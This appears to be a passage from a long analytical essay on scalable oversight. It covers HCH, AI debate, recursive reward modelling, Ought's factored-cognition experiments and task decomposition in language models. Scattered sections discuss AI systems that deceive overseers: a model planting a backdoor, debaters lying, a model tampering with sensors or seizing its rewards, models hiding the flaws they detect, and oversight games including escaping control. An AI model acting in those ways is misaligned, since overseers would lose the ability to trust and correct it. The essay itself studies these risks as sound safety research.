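| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a program that always finishes | Strong HCH, market making with pointers |

In approval-based amplification, the person scores the model's answers with the model's help instead of writing answers for it to copy. Recursive reward modelling uses models trained on easier tasks to help the person evaluate a model on a harder one. In market making, one model predicts what the person will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question the opponent, who must answer each question without seeing its other answers. All the results are lower bounds, so a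 scheme may be able to do more than the table shows.

The table is a limited guide to what real people can do, because they are not polynomial-time algorithms. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that he could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete and has no known polynomial-time method. But he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person in the tree has 15 minutes. Another reader observed that a problem belongs to P if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. Printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has always been in P, because a program could contain the proof, but mathematicians still took centuries to find one.

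A commenter separately objected to the assumption of perfect training. As far as anyone knows, no machine people could build would solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently. The commenter concluded that real models will never reach the optimum for which the schemes' safety arguments hold, so those arguments don't show that real models are safe. Hubinger accepted the main point and said the schemes need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

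Later work on debate changed how the theory represents the person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle that any computation can consult in a single step. This fits real people better, since researchers can ask someone a question but can't write down the algorithm she uses to answer it. But it doesn't make the tree any more trustworthy. Irving explains that the complexity theory of debate assumes that some large computation, typically a recursive tree that consults people, would give a safe answer if somebody ran it in full, which is the claim in dispute for HCH.

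### Power and understanding

Hubinger's proofs depend on the trees in which people least understand what they are doing. Each person applies one rule of a machine without knowing what the machine is for. Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of tree in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he worried about people "running AGI code that they don't understand". One commenter found Hubinger's results useful as a check on the schemes but less convincing than the original result about debate, because he didn't expect any of the schemes to work by simulating Turing machines.

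The people in the adding machine can follow their instructions perfectly and still be unable to notice a mistake. Suppose someone changes one rule, so that the machine leaves a 0 as it is and stops. The third person now writes 0, and eleven plus one comes out as 1000, which is eight in binary. None of the three people can notice the error, and they would be just as unaware if the rules belonged to a program looking for ways to deceive its users.

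A copy who merges two lists knows that both should already be in order. If she finds a 9 followed by a 4, she can tell that somebody below her made a mistake and ask for that list again. The tree could also sort the numbers by simulating a Turing machine, with the same result if nothing went wrong, but then she couldn't catch errors this way.

HCH needs decompositions that are powerful and that the people at the nodes understand well enough to notice when something is wrong. Sorting meets both requirements, but programmers have already worked out how to divide it, so the people in the tree only have to follow their method. Harth's argument is about problems that nobody has a method for yet, where finding the right division may be most of the work. The universality proofs don't help with those problems, because the proofs start with a machine that somebody has already designed.

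## Debate and recursive reward modelling, which rely on HCH to different degrees

In imitative amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions herself, so she can't solve a problem that she can't see how to divide. Debate gives the job of finding subquestions to two AI models that argue with each other in front of her. Recursive reward modelling lets one model do the whole task undivided, while people and their AI helpers divide only the work of judging the result. Neither scheme requires the whole case for HCH to hold, but debate relies on more of it than recursive reward modelling does.

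### Debate follows one branch of the tree

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. After training, the developer can ask a model for its opening answer and skip the debate.

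In a small version of one of their examples, Alice and Bob have to say how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but Alice says seven. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | What Bob challenges |
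|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16, which has 2 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16, which has 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16, which has none |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to add some small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A tree of people would have tested all 16 numbers. With about a billion numbers, Alice would divide her claim 30 times and the judge would still test only one of them. If Alice had claimed six and given the true count at every step, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

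Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. Asked where the judge should go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after each statement. The debate ends when one side no longer believes it can change her mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to her original answer of Alaska.

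*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) links debate to factored cognition because in both, a person only has to deal with something small enough to manage. In debate, though, the debaters do the searching. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, since Bob will name a better place than Alice's if there is one. A person using amplification would need more levels of subquestions as the list of destinations grew. Debate also helps with the photo app review, where the person at the root of the tree missed the leak because she never asked what passes between functions. If Alice claims that the app is safe, Bob can win by pointing at the thumbnail, even if the judge would not have thought to ask about it.

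### What honest play requires

The case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its strategy. They regard the claim as an empirical one that may hold for only some questions and judges.

Irving and colleagues' theory of debate assumes a judge of limited ability who never makes a mistake. Real judges have *belief bias*, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. The judge must also accept that one refuted point settles the debate, even if the loser made several other points that she found moving. And she may have to check a step in a proof without knowing what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this,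 and they think experiments with people are needed to find out whether debate works.

The debaters have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues would ensure this by using the same neural network for both. The debaters also have to remain rivals, and training has to bring them close to the best possible play. Training might go in circles instead. Both models could become honest and forget how to spot lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying and win for a while. Nobody knows whether debaters that play close to the best possible way, but not perfectly, would be honest. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a later version of debate in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time.

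Even perfect debaters need a claim that can be divided so that an error in the whole shows up in at least one part. If a total count is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, but a false story can consist entirely of believable steps. Suppose Alice claims that a fair coin came up heads 30 times in a row, and nobody kept a record. Each toss is plausible, though the whole run has a chance of about one in a billion. Irving and colleagues raise this problem for simulations with random steps, where Alice could choose the random outcome at each step to reach the ending she wants. Bob can sometimes find an overall measure that shows she is wrong, but they don't think he always can. Obfuscated arguments cause similar trouble without any randomness. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the faulty step.

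In the one experiment in "AI safety via debate", two programs, one honest and one lying, tried to convince an image classifier about a handwritten digit. The classifier could see only the pixels they revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The lying program had to commit to a false answer in advance, and did much better without that rule. The result fits the theory, but the programs could reveal only real pixels, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can make false statements.

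People still have to trust the tree in debate, even though they don't have to run it, because the judge hears only one path and treats its end as evidence about all the arguments she didn't hear. But the debaters, unlike the people in HCH, can make points that no person would have thought of.

### Recursive reward modelling divides the evaluation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts from a method that works when people can judge results. A user rates what a model does, a second model learns to predict her ratings, and the first model learns to do whatever gets a high prediction. For results she can't judge alone, the paper proposes training helper models on easier tasks in the same way. She would then use the helpers to rate the model that does the harder task.

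One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole novel each time she gave a rating, and she can't do that often enough to train the model. So separate helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the prose. Each helper's job is much easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The user then rates the novel based on the helpers' reports.

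The model does all the writing itself, so it can keep the whole plot in mind and use ideas that no tree of people working on separate pieces would have reached. Harth's and Wentworth's objections therefore have less force here, but they still apply to the evaluation, which the user has to divide. Leike and colleagues say this division must be exhaustive, because the model may push any aspect she leaves out in an arbitrary direction. For example, if no helper checks for plagiarism, a model that copies scenes from an obscure novel may get better ratings than one that writes its own.

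A forgotten question is therefore more dangerous than it was in the photo app review, where nobody had trained the app to exploit the gap. Leike and colleagues suggest asking one model for a list of aspects to check and another for aspects missing from the list. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the models they help train. They think that if the errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that every model in the series is aligned. They also compare the scheme to a company in which each manager only has to judge the people who report directly to her. This comparison won't reassure anyone who shares Wentworth's view of companies.

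### Is it easier to evaluate than to generate?

Jan Leike gave his fullest argument for the scheme in December 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, a person with AI help has an advantage over an equally capable AI system producing the work. He doesn't expect the advantage to last for ever, but he only needs it to last until OpenAI can supervise an AI system that does alignment research better than people can. That system can then help with what comes next.

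Leike gives many examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours, while its four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree may both be wrong.

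Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Customers can't easily tell whether a food supplement works, and the market is full of bad ones. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. His example is a malicious model that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. If she also can't run suspicious code, he thinks rewriting the code could be easier than finding the flaw.

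Leike acknowledges that none of this proves the principle for alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* says that some parts of the field are easier to evaluate than others, so the principle may hold for only some of the work OpenAI wants to automate.

An evaluator could catch something that a model of similar strength is trying to hide by rejecting work that lacks supporting evidence. Leike imagines a model that writes code relying on some large number being prime, without giving any evidence that it is. The evaluator's assistant can point out the missing evidence without knowing whether the number is prime, and the evaluator then rejects the code, whether the model has a good hunch or is trying to sneak in a bug. The drawback is that the evaluator also rejects good work. A model might be able to design a safe and useful drug without being able to explain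 why it is safe, and the evaluator then has to do without the drug or take the risk of testing it.

As evidence, Leike's post cites an OpenAI experiment in which people found 50% more flaws in a text when a model wrote critiques for them, although the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. OpenAI also compared how well models could recognise flawed answers with how well their critiques revealed the flaws. A large gap would mean that the models could detect flaws they weren't reporting. Leike found the gap surprisingly small, but he was worried that it didn't shrink in larger models.

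A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal to automate alignment research, raised the more basic objection that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Someone replied that it is very unclear how big a problem this is for alignment research. Leike answers that such measures can stay useful for a while before they fail, so his argument depends on noticing the failure in time.

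### An exchange under OpenAI's announcement

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP, the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and using it to solve the rest of the problem. In a comment on the LessWrong post *linkpost introducing superalignment*, Wei Dai asked how the plan related to older work on amplification and debate.

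Christiano replied that Leike's safety argument for recursive reward modelling is quite different from the one for iterated amplification. It "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH" and relies instead on claims about the balance between attack and defence when teams of weak agents face strong ones. He added that both schemes still involve dividing tasks and training a series of smarter models.

Dai, who attributes this remark to "Paul", asked someone from OpenAI what it meant. The reply evidently came from Leike, who wasn't entirely sure but guessed that Christiano meant supervising every step by which a model produces its output. Leike was more optimistic about training models to report all the problems they know of in other models' work. He thought it was important to understand whether a smart agent could sneak something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human supervisor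 assisted by a similarly smart AI system.

This is a more modest claim than the case for HCH. The supervisor doesn't have to show that centuries of her own reflection would lead to wisdom, only that she and her assistant can catch the tricks of one opponent. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can deliberately hide flaws in code and count how many a team finds. But Dai's doubt about the reliability of human reasoning still applies, since a person decides what counts as a problem. Dai also thinks the burden of proof is misplaced. He argues that laboratories should have much stronger theoretical foundations before they try to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years, but that in practice critics have to convince them the plan won't work.

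### Judging a plan on paper or by its results

Christiano's main disagreement with Leike, as far as he could identify one, was about when to evaluate a model's actions. He preferred to evaluate a proposed action before anyone carries it out. He thought Leike saw a larger role for AI systems that run experiments and get feedback on the results, much as an employee does.

Suppose a model that runs a warehouse proposes rearranging all the shelves. Its overseer could judge the plan before it is carried out, with help from her helpers' answers to her questions. The model may have learned from experience that the new layout saves time, but if she can't see why, she rejects it. She could instead let the model go ahead and reward it for how many orders the sensors record by the end of the month. The model can then use everything it knows, but it can also earn the reward by tampering with the sensors.

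Christiano worries about a much worse version of the tampering, where AI systems abruptly take control of their sensors, their rewards or the computers they run on, because that gets them the most reward. Judging plans on paper makes this less likely but loses useful plans. It may also carry a hidden risk, because if a model could do far better than the plans the overseer approves, it understands things about the world that she doesn't and is in a better position to deceive her.

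In 2023 he didn't think either drawback was large yet. He thought that judging on paper was competitive in most areas and that people might get a huge amount of research out of AI systems before a takeover became a serious risk, though he expected the risk to become large eventually. He imagined that developers would mix the two methods and adjust the mixture as they learned what worked and what was risky. He couldn't tell what Leike's position was, and Leike's post leaves the question open.

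An overseer who waits for results learns some things from them that she would otherwise have to work out in advance. If she judges without waiting, she has only her own reasoning and that of her helpers, so she needs something like universality, the ability to find out whatever the model knows. Christiano's preferred form of supervision therefore depends more on HCH than Leike's does.

The table compares both schemes with imitative amplification and with approval-based amplification, in which the person scores answers instead of writing them.

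| Scheme | What gets divided | Who combines the parts | What HCH contributes to the case for trust | What happens if the division is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | The question | The person, or a model that copies her | Everything, since the model aims to answer as HCH would | The model learns the tree's mistakes |
| Approval-based amplification | The judging of an answer | The person, who gives a score | A great deal, since the scores should be the ones a good tree would give | The model learns answers with faults that nobody asks about |
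| Debate | The argument for an answer | Nobody combines all of them, and the judge decides from one path | The idea that the full tree of arguments leads to the right answer | A false claim can win because no single part of it looks wrong |
| Recursive reward modelling | The judging of a result | The person, who reads the helpers' reports | Little, since the case depends on whether helped evaluators can beat a similar model | The model exploits whatever the evaluation leaves out |

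### Evidence about attackers and defenders

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the balance. They had language models play four games in which an overseer has to stop an attacker. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating G and the attacker has rating A, the overseer's chance of winning is

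1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. They then estimated how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

They used these estimates to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Smaller steps make oversight easier at each step but require more steps, all of which must succeed. The last column of the table shows the highest chance of success they found for a chain spanning 400 points of general ability.

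| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one deceiver in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

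Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though debate still looks like the best method. Single debates on a set of trivia questions gave a more encouraging result, with better judges doing better and better debaters gaining no advantage over the judges.

Backdoor code is the closest to Leike's test, and its results count against his view. According to the fitted lines, overseers have the advantage when both sides are weak, but attackers improve faster and eventually overtake overseers of the same general ability. However, the smarter attackers were no better at hiding their flaws, only more likely to write a backdoor that worked. The overseers were also single models, not people with assistants trained to help them. Engels and colleagues didn't run the chains, but calculated the chances from fitted lines, assuming that the trends continue.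 The results are a reason to doubt that defenders have a general advantage, but the percentages deserve little weight.

Leike's supervisor also has to resist believing a system that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people who answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a language model they knew was usually but not always right. The participants answered 55% of the questions correctly alone and 71% with the model's help. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so the participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

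Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This gave no significant advantage overall. It did make people less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis behind this last result. In a second study, people checked a model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

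An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, since people with a model's help did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise believed the model, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

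These participants were not experts, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. The model was making ordinary mistakes, not trying to hide anything, and had not been trained to find faults in its own answers. Leike could fairly say that these conditions are very different from those of a motivated supervisor with a good assistant. But in recursive reward modelling, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation with each new model and relies more on her helpers, so a habit of deferring to them would matter increasingly.

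*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formally models a judge who listens to two advisers. In the version meant to capture the usual case, both advisers are more capable than she is. If they end up agreeing, she almost always accepts their answer, and if they disagree, she almost always picks one of the two, so she will rarely correct a mistake that both make. Debate should produce more disagreement because it rewards each side for exposing the other's mistakes, but two debaters that share one neural network will probably miss many of the same mistakes.

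## Whether groups succeed when each person sees only a fragment

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran several experiments to test whether people can solve hard problems by working in short pieces. Participants solved programming puzzles, answered questions about short texts and judged arguments, usually with too little time or information to understand the whole task.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

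*Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an experiment that 103 volunteers took part in between September and November 2018. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and expected the relay to be much slower.

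The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. In a progress update, Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, or about 47 hours of work. That is nearly 12 hours per solved problem, but most of the relays stopped early, so it would be unfair to compare this with the 20 to 90 minutes one programmer might have needed. The average problem got seven turns, so many groups had no more time than that, and they spent some of it reading each other's notes. Nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are "probably less efficient" when they work this way.

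The longest relay is more informative because its failure is harder to explain by lack of time. Forty-one people spent almost seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one line of the code was wrong, and nobody had fixed it by the time the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think the program had become too large and complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read it. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug was rarely self-contained, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

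Ought gave three explanations for the poor results. Players needed several attempts to learn to prepare the next person's turn instead of rushing ahead, and most played only a few times. Some could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time. Since the players were strangers, they also couldn't trust that the code they inherited was correct. Goldhaber later said that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, and that there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition.

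John Wentworth tells a harsher story, which he heard from a participant. People used up their turns trying to catch up, kept repeating each other's work, and mostly didn't build on earlier progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth says this basically matches the official account.

It matches Goldhaber and Evans's account on the time people lost to reading and on the messy notes. But they don't mention anyone who solved a whole problem alone, and some of their examples show progress that accumulated. On one problem, volunteers quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 turns produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The volunteers solved only four problems, at least one of them jointly, so the lone solver could have solved at most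 three. If somebody did solve a problem in ten minutes, that problem was also too easy to test whether people can combine their work.

The relay should not change many minds, because some supporters of factored cognition expected it to go badly. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah considered a harder puzzle that might take one person five hours. He guessed that ten-minute turns would make the work more than 50 times slower, so the group would need over 1,500 people. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would work out the answer and ignore the first four.

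### Questions divided into trees

The relay was a test of what Ought calls iteration, but Ought also tested trees. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with about 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that the group could learn to answer these questions reliably, but suspected that its experiments hadn't reached the hard part yet.

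In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to divide tasks to asking them to divide the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and experts who can already produce good answers don't need a tree to do so. Ought had also found that dividing any interesting task took an extremely large tree.

The new experiments resembled debate. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the critic's review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick her. She could ask them up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who used the same process to decide which reply was honest. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

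Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win. Instead, many of their tricks worked only for this game, and Ought's own staff also struggled to invent better ones. The trees were also still too large. In the most extreme case, 22 people completed 195 pieces of work over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts follow just one branch. It also decided to design strategies itself and test them on much smaller trees.

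### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert from Ought's staff read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert attacked every step, using only quotations.

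Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations, and no judge saw the review itself. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It analysed 49 arguments in this form, about half of them for false claims, and compared the verdicts with those of the experts who had read everything.

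| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that matched the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and some quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, to keep false claims out. In the last row, a step failed if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being true. Under a less extreme rule, which used the lower end of the judges' estimates and a 50% threshold, only 59% of verdicts matched the expert's. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. On average they also leaned towards believing claims, including false ones, and adding more judges would not remove that shared bias.

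The experiment shows that people who see only fragments can sometimes detect a bad argument, since judges who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. But the factored cognition hypothesis also requires that longer chains of small steps achieve more than short ones. The improvement from 65% to 69% is not evidence of that, and Ought did not claim it was. Some judges in the longer arguments also had more text to read.

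Requiring every step to pass also makes longer sound arguments more likely to fail. The arguments in the last row had 4.2 steps on average. If good steps passed independently of each other, a pass rate of 81% per step would be enough to explain why only ten of the 24 true claims passed. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Longer arguments would need much more reliable judges or a less strict way to combine their verdicts.

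Ought also studied the nine false claims accepted under the less extreme rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But it was the film's artistic treatment of history that excited the reviewer. The person attacking the argument couldn't point this out, because no quotation stated it. This is the same kind of failure as in the photo app review, where true sub-answers led to a wrong conclusion.

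Other evidence didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Clues scattered through the full review made it clear that they were immature adults. Of the 12 true claims that failed, six had only indirect support, such as a paragraph that is clearly favourable although no single sentence in it is. Ought expected larger trees to help. They may help with scattered facts, but it is less clear how a person could pass on the overall impression of a paragraph without somebody reading all of it.

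### Why Ought moved on

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, at first a tool to help people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains the change by saying that "human work doesn't get us to that scale". Ought still expected to need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, but called them "yet unproven approaches". In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai said the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment, but he got no reply there.

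Ought gave a fuller explanation when it took questions from the public in August 2022. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right way to divide it. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the task was too hard or the method didn't work, and their findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". With a product, they knew which tasks mattered. Elicit had by then become a research assistant that used factored cognition itself. For instance, it might split the question of whether a medical study was double-blind into whether the participants knew who had received the placebo and whether the researchers did. Ought was still using the idea, but had stopped its experiments with people before finding out whether the method worked for them.

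### Which excuses are fair

Supporters can fairly object that the relay arranged people in a line rather than a tree. A person in a tree can request a specific piece of work and check the result, whereas a relay player inherits whatever the last player left. This objection doesn't apply to Ought's other experiments, which used trees and were also slow or unreliable.

Supporters can also point out that most relay players had practised for less than an hour, while HCH could consist of people who have practised dividing questions for months. But Ought's staff spent much longer on the problem and still had trouble finding good strategies, so training may not be enough. Supporters who make this argument should predict how much training would help.

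The turns may have been too short. Shah would have been significantly more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes, and cousin_it's tree gives each person a day. The hypothesis could well be true for turns of a day and false for turns of ten minutes. But if supporters can ask for longer turns after every failure, turns will eventually be long enough for one person to do the whole task without dividing it. Supporters therefore have to say in advance how much longer than a turn the task may be.

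No experiment with people could refute the hypothesis if only enormous trees work. One defender of the approach said he didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, such as automating part of the work. That forecast is reasonable, but it means that a small tree's failure isn't evidence against the hypothesis, and we can only guess whether a large tree would succeed. Researchers can still test Shah's condition that a small tree should do at least slightly better than one person.

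### An experiment that could change minds

A good experiment would use tasks on which supporters of factored cognition and critics like Wentworth expect different results. It could use 20 problems that take a skilled person about five hours and that nobody in a trial group could solve in 30 minutes. People with no stake in the result should choose the problems, since Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments in its own study.

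Three groups of similar ability would each get 60 hours of work per problem. That gives the divided group 12 times as long as one person needs, about the slowdown Ought saw with the SAT questions.

| Group | How it spends 60 hours | What each person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 120 people for 30 minutes each | One question and the replies to her own subquestions |
| Separate attempts | 120 people for 30 minutes each | The whole problem, but nobody else's work |
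| Full context | 10 people for 6 hours each | The whole problem and all her own notes |

The people in the divided group would first spend 20 hours practising on other problems with a written manual. The organisers could not change the manual once the test began. The other groups would practise solving problems for as long. Nobody would work on the same problem twice, and the person at the root would have to submit a single answer without a website to tell her whether it was right. The group making separate attempts would succeed if any of its members did, so a lone solver like the one in Wentworth's story couldn't make division look better than it is.

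The organisers would also give the divided group only 30 turns on some problems, chosen at random. Supporters should predict that the group does better with 120 turns than with 30, and comes close to the people with full context. Wentworth should predict that the group does hardly better than the separate attempts. If he were right, and most of the people with full context succeeded, supporters could no longer blame the group's poor results on the relay format, untrained participants or problems that were too hard.

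Half of the problems should resemble Wentworth's example of the lawyer and the business owner. He is more optimistic about mathematics than about work that involves the real world, so programming puzzles alone wouldn't test his view fairly. The organisers could give the group a long contract and an equally long description of what the client wants, too much for anyone to read in 30 minutes, and ask which clauses would harm her. They would plant the harmful clauses so that each looked harmless to anyone who had read only one of the two documents.

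## What language models show about dividing work among copies

Ought gave up its experiments partly because nobody can hire enough people to fill a large tree. Language models remove that obstacle, since a developer can start a thousand copies of a model within minutes, give each one a different piece of a task, and repeat the run the next day with one thing changed. By 2026 researchers had built many systems in which a model hands parts of its work to other copies. These systems provide far more evidence than Ought had about whether dividing a task raises ability. They provide less evidence about trustworthiness than about ability, and the two need separate tests because a tree of models can answer more questions correctly than one model and still be easier to corrupt.

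### Summaries of books the judges had not read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Christiano and Leike managed the team, which took its method from amplification and recursive reward modelling. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, too few for a whole novel. A fixed program cut the book into passages, so neither the model nor a person had to decide how to divide it. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of roughly a dozen neighbouring summaries, and so on until one summary was left. It did the same job at every node in this tree of summaries. Three levels of combining summaries were enough for books of several hundred thousand words.

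Trained labellers who had not read the books wrote some example summaries. They also compared pairs of summaries that the model had written for the same node and picked the better one. A labeller judging a node near the top saw only the summaries below it, which made the work quick but meant the labeller could not notice an event that a lower summary had left out. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of data from people who read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per item.

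The finished summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. They contained important events, but often omitted important details or missed the broader context. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with him winning the presidency, whereas the best human summary covers his childhood, his marriage and his years in the Senate. A summary from a version of the model with less training introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining why she is in the book. Each node received summaries of what came before its passage but nothing about what came after, so the model summarised the second chapter, for example, without information about which details the ending would make important.

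The tree helped people find mistakes because they could trace an isolated claim to the passage it came from. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether dividing the work makes a model more capable, because GPT-3 could not read a whole book at once, which left no undivided performance to compare against. It also didn't test whether labellers would catch a model that was trying to mislead them.

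*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) dealt more directly with whether a model's reasoning can be trusted. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the text may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the real process. The paper compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model wrote subquestions, answered each one in a separate *context* (the text a model works from when it writes), and then combined the answers.

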